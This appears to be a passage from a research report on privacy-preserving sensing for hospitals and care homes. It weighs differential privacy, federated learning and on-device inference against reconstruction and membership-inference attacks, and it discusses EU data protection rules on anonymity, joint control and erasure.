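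Differentially private training works worst on small datasets, because they have fewer examples to average out the added noise. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) split datasets among 3, 5 and then 10 participants, and accuracy fell and ε rose with each split, meaning weaker privacy. A federation of small care homes would face the same problem. Clipping most reduces the influence of the examples the model predicts worst, and these may well come from people who move differently from everyone else.

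### What the noise costs in accuracy

*GraMFedDHAR* (2025) measured how much privacy protection reduced accuracy on a public dataset of physiotherapy exercises. Volunteers performed the exercises on a pressure mat in front of a depth camera while wearing accelerometers. The paper compared a simple neural network with one that also links similar windows of sensor data in a graph.

| Accuracy in *GraMFedDHAR* | No noise | ε = 1.5 | ε = 0.5 |
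|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, federated | 98.5% | 88.6% | 81.3% |
| Graph network, federated | 99.4% | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| Simple network, central | 96.5% | 73.1% | 67.1% |
| Graph network, central | 98.8% | 90.1% | 80.8% |

At ε = 0.5, the simple federated network makes more than twelve times as many errors as it does without noise. The graph network kept most of its accuracy at ε = 1.5, so the choice of network also matters. Federated training lost less accuracy than central training, probably because averaging many participants' models cancels part of the noise. At ε = 0.1, federated accuracy was around 50% at best, and the model confused subtle exercises such as the pelvic tilt with more dominant ones. These experiments set δ at one in a thousand, but δ is usually made extremely small, and a smaller δ would require more noise.

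Noise harms recognition of some categories more than others. In *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, which concerns predicting high blood pressure, it harmed recognition of healthy people more than recognition of patients. Overall accuracy can therefore hide a large drop on the rare events that a ward most needs to detect.

Some published privacy budgets are too large to give meaningful protection. Ndeko and colleagues added noise to the activations in their split-learning system, and accuracy fell by about 12% at ε = 80 and 22% at ε = 50. They use a variant of the definition of differential privacy, but e^50 is a number with 22 digits, so a budget that large guarantees practically nothing.

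Sivangi and colleagues reduced the accuracy lost to privacy-protecting noise in software that locates body joints in camera images. They used public images to find which parameter changes matter most, then discarded the noise in all other directions. They also treated a coarser version of each private image as public and added noise only to what the software learned from the full image. At ε = 0.8, the software placed 82.6% of joints within half a head's length of the right spot, recovering 73% of the accuracy lost with standard noise. For a patient filmed in bed, the protection depends on what the public version is allowed to show.

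Other researchers add the noise to Wi-Fi signals before sharing them. Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing*, convert each few seconds of CSI into a map of which frequencies occur when, clip it and add noise, with less noise in the parts that matter for recognising activity. On public recordings of up to five people moving at once, they report these results at ε = 1:

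- The macro-F1 for activities fell from 86.4% to 81.3%, or to 76.1% if they spread the noise evenly.
- An attacker's success in telling the six participants apart fell from 82.5% to 35.8%, where guessing would give 16.7%.
- In a separate test, the average error in measuring breathing rose from 0.92 to 1.18 breaths a minute.

At ε = 0.5, the macro-F1 was 78.2% and identification fell to 27.1%. At ε = 2, the macro-F1 was 83.0%.

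These figures look too good to be consistent with the definition. Yilmaz and colleagues apply the budget to each window they release. At ε = 1, software that reads a released window can be at most 2.7 times as likely to output "walking" when the person is walking as when they are lying down. It can therefore distinguish between two equally common activities correctly at most 73% of the time, and a macro-F1 of 81.3% across nine activities is hard to reconcile with that limit. The noise was probably weaker than the stated budget implies.

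The same limit rules out differential privacy for live alarms. If a sensor adds enough noise to each window of data to meet ε = 1, a detector that catches 90% of falls must also give a false alarm in at least 33% of the windows without a fall, because 0.9 ÷ 2.7 is about 0.33. Better software cannot avoid this, since the guarantee works by making a fall look much like any other moment. Differential privacy therefore fits the training stage, where it can hide whether a particular person's recordings contributed to the model. The finished detector can then read that person's signal inside the sensor without added noise.

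Adding noise to the live signal does make sense where nobody needs to recognise anything from it. *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback* (Seif, Kludze and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the beamforming feedback information (BFI) that devices send to an access point. Normally a device rounds each angle to the nearest permitted value. In this scheme it chooses at random between the two nearest values, with probabilities that satisfy differential privacy. The access point can still aim its signal, but an eavesdropper gets a less precise estimate of how fast people are moving. The scheme needs no new hardware, but the simulations covered only an access point with two antennas.

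### What the studies of federated learning leave out

In a 2025 survey, Li and colleagues reviewed 211 studies that applied federated learning to sensing people, selected from 15,323 papers found in a search up to November 2023. They left out inpatient care, so the survey covers everyday monitoring rather than hospital wards. They checked whether each study dealt with problems such as privacy attacks, communication overhead, differences between participants' data and differences between their devices.

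Most of the studies treated basic federated learning as private enough on its own. Li and colleagues reject this view because attackers can extract information from model updates. They counted a study as addressing privacy if it used a defence, such as differential privacy or secure aggregation, or analysed possible attacks. Only six of the 47 studies they list under human activity recognition, excluding gestures and driving, met this criterion.

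Differences between devices received the least attention in the survey, with only five of the 47 activity-recognition studies addressing them. Researchers can easily simulate participants with different data, but collecting recordings on different equipment is laborious. A group of care homes would face this problem from the start if one home used mattress strips from one manufacturer and the next used ceiling radar.

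Many studies also made the task artificially simple. Li and colleagues give the example of dividing recordings of 12 people among four simulated participants. More than half of the studies gave every participant neatly labelled data, which real participants seldom have. Labelling matters for privacy as well as accuracy, because a care home that trains on its own residents needs someone to record which parts of the data contain a fall, a walk or a restless night. If it has to film residents to label the radar signal, federated learning keeps the radar data on site, but the labelling puts a camera in the bedroom. Methods that learn from unlabelled recordings could reduce the need for labels, but only nine of the 47 studies used any.

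### Which designs have run on real wards and in care homes

The depth camera that Kamo and colleagues installed in a Japanese home ran inference on the device during real care. In English psychiatric wards, by contrast, staff outside the room can open the cameras' video.

Federated learning works outside the laboratory in other fields. Li and colleagues describe a Google phone keyboard that learned to predict words from the typing of consenting users. A phone could join only while it was idle, charging and on a stable connection. Bedside sensors are never idle and patients do not wear wristbands while they charge, so a hospital could more easily run the training on a local server. Hospitals have also used federated learning to outline tumours on scans, which specialists label as part of their work.

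The activity-recognition studies of federated and split learning described above used recordings of volunteers, almost all from public datasets. The "clients" were usually portions of one dataset on the researchers' own equipment. The *GraMFedDHAR* experiments, for example, ran on a single desktop computer. Such tests can compare algorithms fairly, but they leave out the network failures, replaced sensors, missing labels and changing patients of a working ward.

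A care home can keep residents' recordings in the room without waiting for federated learning. Its supplier can train a model centrally on recordings that frail volunteers agreed to share, then install the finished model in the sensor, where it runs locally and sends out only alerts.

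## Do federated and on-device systems meet the legal and ethical objections?

Experiments have shown that the updates a hospital sends out in federated learning can reveal information about its patients, which contradicts the privacy argument for it. European regulators treat these updates as outside data protection law only when there is evidence for the particular system. On-device inference has a stronger privacy case because no recording leaves the sensor, but it doesn't resolve most of the objections that patients have raised.

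### What can someone reconstruct from a model update?

An update can contain a barely disguised training record. Suppose a hospital's software reduces a window of movement to two features, 0.3 and 0.8. An artificial neuron multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive. During training, the software calculates the model's error, say 0.5, and how much each parameter should change. The change is the error times the feature for a weight, and the error alone for the bias.

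- Weights: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- Bias: 0.5

A server that receives these three numbers can divide the first two by the third and get back 0.3 and 0.8.

Hospitals train on many windows at once, which normally hides the individual windows. If a second window has the features 0.9 and 0.2 and the same error as the first, the server receives the sums 0.60, 0.50 and 1.00. Dividing the first two sums by the third gives 0.6 and 0.5, an average that matches neither window.

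A dishonest server can get around this because it can choose the parameters of the model it sends out. It can set one neuron's bias so that both windows activate it, and another's so that only the second window does. Subtracting one result from the other leaves the first window. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches for such settings over several rounds and can confirm when it has isolated a single record. Against a participant training on 2,048 American census records, the attack recovered every record exactly within 11 rounds. On the UCI smartphone recordings, where each record holds 561 features of one window plus the activity label, rounding errors stopped it from recovering the whole set.

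The conditions favoured the attacker because the participant used a simple network, accepted the server's parameters without checking them, and sent its update after a single training step. Hospitals usually train for longer between uploads. When Diana and colleagues tested the attack with longer training on census data, it recovered between 25% and 84% of 1,024 records in 30 rounds. It recovered the fewest when the participant trained longest and in the smallest batches. They did not test the attack against defences such as differential privacy.

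Researchers disagree about how realistic such attacks are. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks relied on strong assumptions, and that combining defences could protect against the best ones with little loss of accuracy. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued in *Learning to Invert* that such tests underestimated the risk. They trained a model on similar data to reconstruct inputs from updates, and it broke existing defences on images and text.

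More recent work gives some support to the sceptics. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, cites research suggesting that large batches and several local training steps make reconstructions less accurate. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) points to a gap between attacks under controlled conditions and the risk in real deployments. A hospital that trains for a long time on many patients before each upload is therefore much harder to attack than most laboratory examples. It should still check the models it receives, because a dishonest server would need to send unusual parameters to reconstruct its data.

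Statistics calculated on the device can leak private information too. A matrix profile records how closely each stretch of a recording resembles the most similar stretch elsewhere in it, and analysts often consider it safe to share. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have accurately reconstructed a recording from its matrix profile. A manufacturer that collects "only statistics" from a mattress strip therefore needs to test what those statistics reveal.

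### Recognising a person without reconstructing the recording

Membership inference means working out whether someone's data helped to train a model. This may be all an attacker needs to know. If everyone in the training data had dementia, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis.

*Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a related attack on five public activity datasets, treating each person as a separate participant. The attack relies on the fact that a model trained on one person's movements is more confident about that person's other recordings than about anyone else's. The server keeps the models that a participant uploads and runs them on recordings whose owners it already knows, to learn how confident the models are when a recording belongs to that participant. It then judges whether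 unlabelled recordings come from the same person.

Half of the test recordings belonged to the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the end of training, the attack was right 66% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. For the 18 people aged 70 to 95 in one dataset, it was right 70% to 88% of the time. Two standard techniques against overfitting did little to prevent the attack.

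The attack requires some of the target's recordings, which a manufacturer might have from an earlier trial. It also requires access to each person's individual model, so it would not work in the same way against a hospital that trains one model on hundreds of patients. Secure aggregation would also block it.

Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, divided the UCI recordings among ten artificial participants with different mixes of activities. The server could tell which participant had sent an update almost 100% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. This matters more when each participant is a wristband whose owner expects to be anonymous than when each is a hospital, whose identity the server usually knows already.

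Clipping the updates and adding light noise cut the attack's accuracy to around 15%, while the model's accuracy fell from about 94% to between 90% and 93%. There are three reasons to doubt this defence. Clipping alone cut the attack's accuracy to 13%, which is odd because the attack already rescales every update to the same length. The mathematical privacy guarantee is practically worthless, since Akarma and colleagues report a privacy budget ε of about 296 for the lighter noise, and their own formula gives more than 1,000. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they also did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

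Stronger noise protects training records better but can make the model useless. In 2025 the standards agency NIST ran an exercise in which four participants trained a model to predict the seed colour of soybean plants from their genes. Attackers had to work out which participant, if any, had used each of 73 records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports the results of the most successful attack on the two less protected versions of the model, and simulates how well the models would work with shorter local training.

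| Privacy budget | Attack's accuracy (guessing: about 26%) | Model's accuracy (guessing: about 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53.4% | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38.4% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 24.7% | 16–47% |

Averages can hide the risk to a few individuals. For one participant, a separate test at ε = 200 identified 4 of the 13 planted examples in the training data while wrongly flagging at most one of 103 others.

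These conditions also helped the attacker, who had one participant's cooperation. The participants had few records, each with 125,767 gene variants, and trained for so long that the models memorised the records. Movement data have fewer features and far more windows, so the trade-off is probably less severe. A small geriatric unit that trains on a handful of patients would be closer to the soybean case.

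With on-device inference, the finished model poses these risks to the people whose recordings trained it. The model reveals nothing about the resident whose bedroom it monitors unless the sensor also trains it on that resident's data.

### Does data protection law still apply?

In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*. The paper, which is not a formal policy position, warns developers not to assume that updates or trained models are anonymous. It accepts that reconstructing training data is difficult and works for only a fraction of the data, but says the controller should assess the risk for each system from the start. It also notes that a site's first local models are especially likely to reveal what data trained them. Even if the updates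 were anonymous, the hospital would still need a legal basis to train on its patients' recordings, and would have to tell the patients it was doing so.

The EDPB, the board of national regulators, had taken a similar view of AI models in general in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A developer that calls a model anonymous must show that nobody is likely to extract training data from it, directly or through queries, by any means they might reasonably use. If a developer unlawfully trained a model that still contains personal data, this can also affect whether others may use it. A care home buying a fall detector should therefore ask whose recordings the supplier used to train it and how the supplier tested it for data leaks.

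The EU's Court of Justice then clarified for whom data must be anonymous. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money in the collapse of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EDPS objected that the SRB had not told them it would share their data with Deloitte.

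In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this a "relative" approach, because the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But the court judged the duty to inform people from the agency's position when it collected their comments, and the agency could identify them. By the same reasoning, if an update is personal data for the hospital, the hospital must tell patients who the recipient will be, even if that recipient could not identify anyone.

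The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board adopted as a draft in July, build on this ruling. Consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about them. The draft lists membership inference and attacks that extract data from AI models as possible ways to draw such inferences.

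Under the draft, an attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person in the dataset, so a low average success rate is not enough. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive. To test an inference, a developer can compare what can be learned from the data with and without a person's record. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, so a strong guarantee for each patient would be good evidence of anonymity.

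Under the draft, the test for whether updates are anonymous also depends on the role of the company that coordinates the training. If the company only carries out the hospitals' instructions, the test is whether the hospitals could identify patients from the data, but if it acts independently, the test is usually whether the company itself could. A hospital that keeps its coordinator under tight control may therefore find it harder to call the updates anonymous than one that hands them to an independent company. The draft limits this loophole by also treating data as personal for an independent recipient if that recipient is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who could identify the patients.

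According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Swedish authorities increasingly regard federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, provided someone assesses the specific risks.

### Who answers for a model that several hospitals train?

Under the GDPR, organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. Three hospitals that agree to train a fall detector together, and choose the data and the method, will usually meet this definition, even if none of them sees the others' recordings. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation with a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for processing visitors' data, although it received only anonymous statistics. The EDPB's draft cites this ruling in support of the view that a controller need not have access to the data.

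Hospitals that are joint controllers must agree who informs patients and who answers their requests, and must make the main points of the agreement available to patients. A patient can still exercise their rights against any of the hospitals. If unlawful training harms a patient, each hospital responsible for the damage can be liable for all of it, and a hospital that pays in full can recover the others' shares. Joint responsibility covers only the processing that the hospitals decide on together, so one hospital is not responsible for the cameras on another's wards.

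As with uploaded recordings, a manufacturer that runs the server on the hospitals' instructions is only their processor. If it designs the training to improve its own product and recruits hospitals to take part, it is probably a controller, even though it receives only model updates. It would then struggle to justify product development as care for these patients. A manufacturer that sells a sensor with a finished model and receives nothing back is usually neither controller nor processor, leaving the care home as the only body responsible for the data under the GDPR.

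### Erasing one person from a trained model

The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some situations, for example if they withdraw consent and the controller has no other legal basis. Exceptions include some health care, and research that erasure would seriously impair. Federated learning makes the recordings easier to delete because they never left the hospital, but removing their influence on the model is much harder.

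The earlier example of federated averaging had three hospitals, which contributed 0.30, 0.24 and 0.14 to a parameter of 0.68. If the third hospital's contribution has to go, the server can recalculate the average from the other two, which held 90% of the data:

(0.30 + 0.24) ÷ 0.9 = 0.60

This works only for a single round. In the next round, the first two hospitals started training from 0.68, so the third hospital's data influenced their later updates. To remove that influence exactly, the hospitals must restart from the last model trained without that data and repeat every later round. They can do this only if they still have their own recordings, but data minimisation may have required them to delete them after training.

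"Unlearning" methods avoid this work by adjusting the finished model until it resembles one that never used the data. But anyone who has both the original and adjusted models can compare them, and the difference reflects what the server removed. *DRAUN* (2025) and *DRAGD* (2025) present attacks that reconstruct data from federated unlearning, so a patient who asks a hospital to remove their data could end up more exposed than before.

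Secure aggregation makes erasure even harder because the server has no access to individual updates and so cannot subtract them. Differential privacy reduces the need for erasure by limiting each person's influence on the model from the start. If that limit is strict enough to make the model anonymous, the right to erasure no longer applies to it, but the noise added to enforce the limit may make the detector less accurate.

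Whether the law requires a hospital to change a trained model when a patient withdraws depends on whether the model contains personal data. Hospitals may not know this when a request arrives, so they should settle it before training. If withdrawal will delete patients' recordings and stop further use but leave the existing model unchanged, hospitals should tell them so. Sensors already running the old model would also need an update, which a care home might never install.

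### What nobody can check if nobody keeps the data

Keeping less data protects patients from misuse but makes it harder to find out whether the system works. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* points out that developers in a federation cannot compare one site's data with another's or check the quality of the whole set. This makes bias harder to detect. Developers also have to watch for faulty or malicious sites that corrupt the shared model, usually by looking for unusual updates, which they cannot do if the federation uses secure aggregation.

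Suppose a care provider suspects that its detector catches 90% of falls among residents who walk unaided but only 70% among those who use walking frames. It would need about 60 falls in each group to have a good chance of confirming a gap this large. At one fall per resident per 1,000 days of monitoring, a home with 20 frame users would need more than eight years to record 60. Fifty such homes together would need two months. Each home could send only its counts of detected and missed falls in each group, without sharing recordings.

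Someone still has to know about the falls a sensor misses, but a sensor that only sends alerts keeps no record of them. Staff reports are a poor substitute, since staff in the Japanese home missed most of the falls. A fair test therefore needs a second way to detect falls for a limited time, perhaps a camera in the rooms of residents who agree to it. This intrudes on a few people temporarily so that everyone else can rely on a sensor that stores nothing.

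Investigators face the same problem after a death. If a resident lies on the floor all night, the family will want to know whether the sensor missed the fall or staff ignored the alarm. A sensor could keep its signal briefly and overwrite it unless someone saves it after an incident. Eight hours of signal from the wristband described earlier would take less than 9 MB. But if the care home alone decides what to save, it can let evidence against itself disappear, so an outside body, such as the inspector, would need the power to require the home to save the signal.

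Many of these questions could be answered from a log of when alarms sounded, who acknowledged them and whether anyone muted them, which would reveal much less about the resident's nights. The log would reveal more about the staff, so the home would have to limit managers' access to it. Residents can normally ask to see their data and correct mistakes, but a resident whose care plan records that they wander at night cannot check this against the signal if the sensor has already deleted it.

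### Objections that remain wherever the software runs

Supporters can reply that these designs remove some of the worst risks. An alerts-only sensor has no video that a nurse could open, a hacker could steal, or a manager could later search for another purpose. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* adds that keeping data local can help a controller show that its processing is proportionate. A bedroom sensor with on-device inference could therefore be lawful where a camera that stores video would not be.

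The benefit of federated learning against data breaches is less clear. If 50 care homes each keep recordings on their own server, and each server has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one is breached is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

Storing data separately in each home has the advantage that a breach exposes only that home's residents, rather than everyone at once. But if each home's server has the same 2% chance of a breach as a central server, a resident's own risk is still 2%. If small homes protect their servers less well than a specialist company would, their residents are at greater risk. This objection does not apply to sensors that store nothing.

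Less viewing and less storage would have solved only part of the problem in Essex. Moving the software into the camera would not have corrected any of the failings the ombudsman found in Miss B's case, such as the trust's failure to ask for her consent. Even a system that sent only alerts could have brought staff in while she was showering.

Federated or on-device processing also does not justify monitoring. If a jail tracks which detainees spend time together, processing the data on their wristbands instead of on a server does not make the tracking any more necessary. Running the software inside the sensor would not help a ward where staff miss alerts or arrive too late, either.

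The institution also keeps control of the device. A sensor that sends only alerts still receives the full signal, and a software update could make it start recording. A hospital patient might learn of the change from the regulator or the press, but a prisoner has almost no way to check. Technical safeguards, such as hardware that cannot transmit the raw signal, can help, but someone independent has to inspect them and publish the findings.

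A good privacy design may lead to more monitoring. A manager who would hesitate to put cameras in 40 bedrooms may readily approve 40 sensors described as "camera-free" and "on-device". The sensors would expose each resident less than a camera would, but many residents would otherwise have had no camera.
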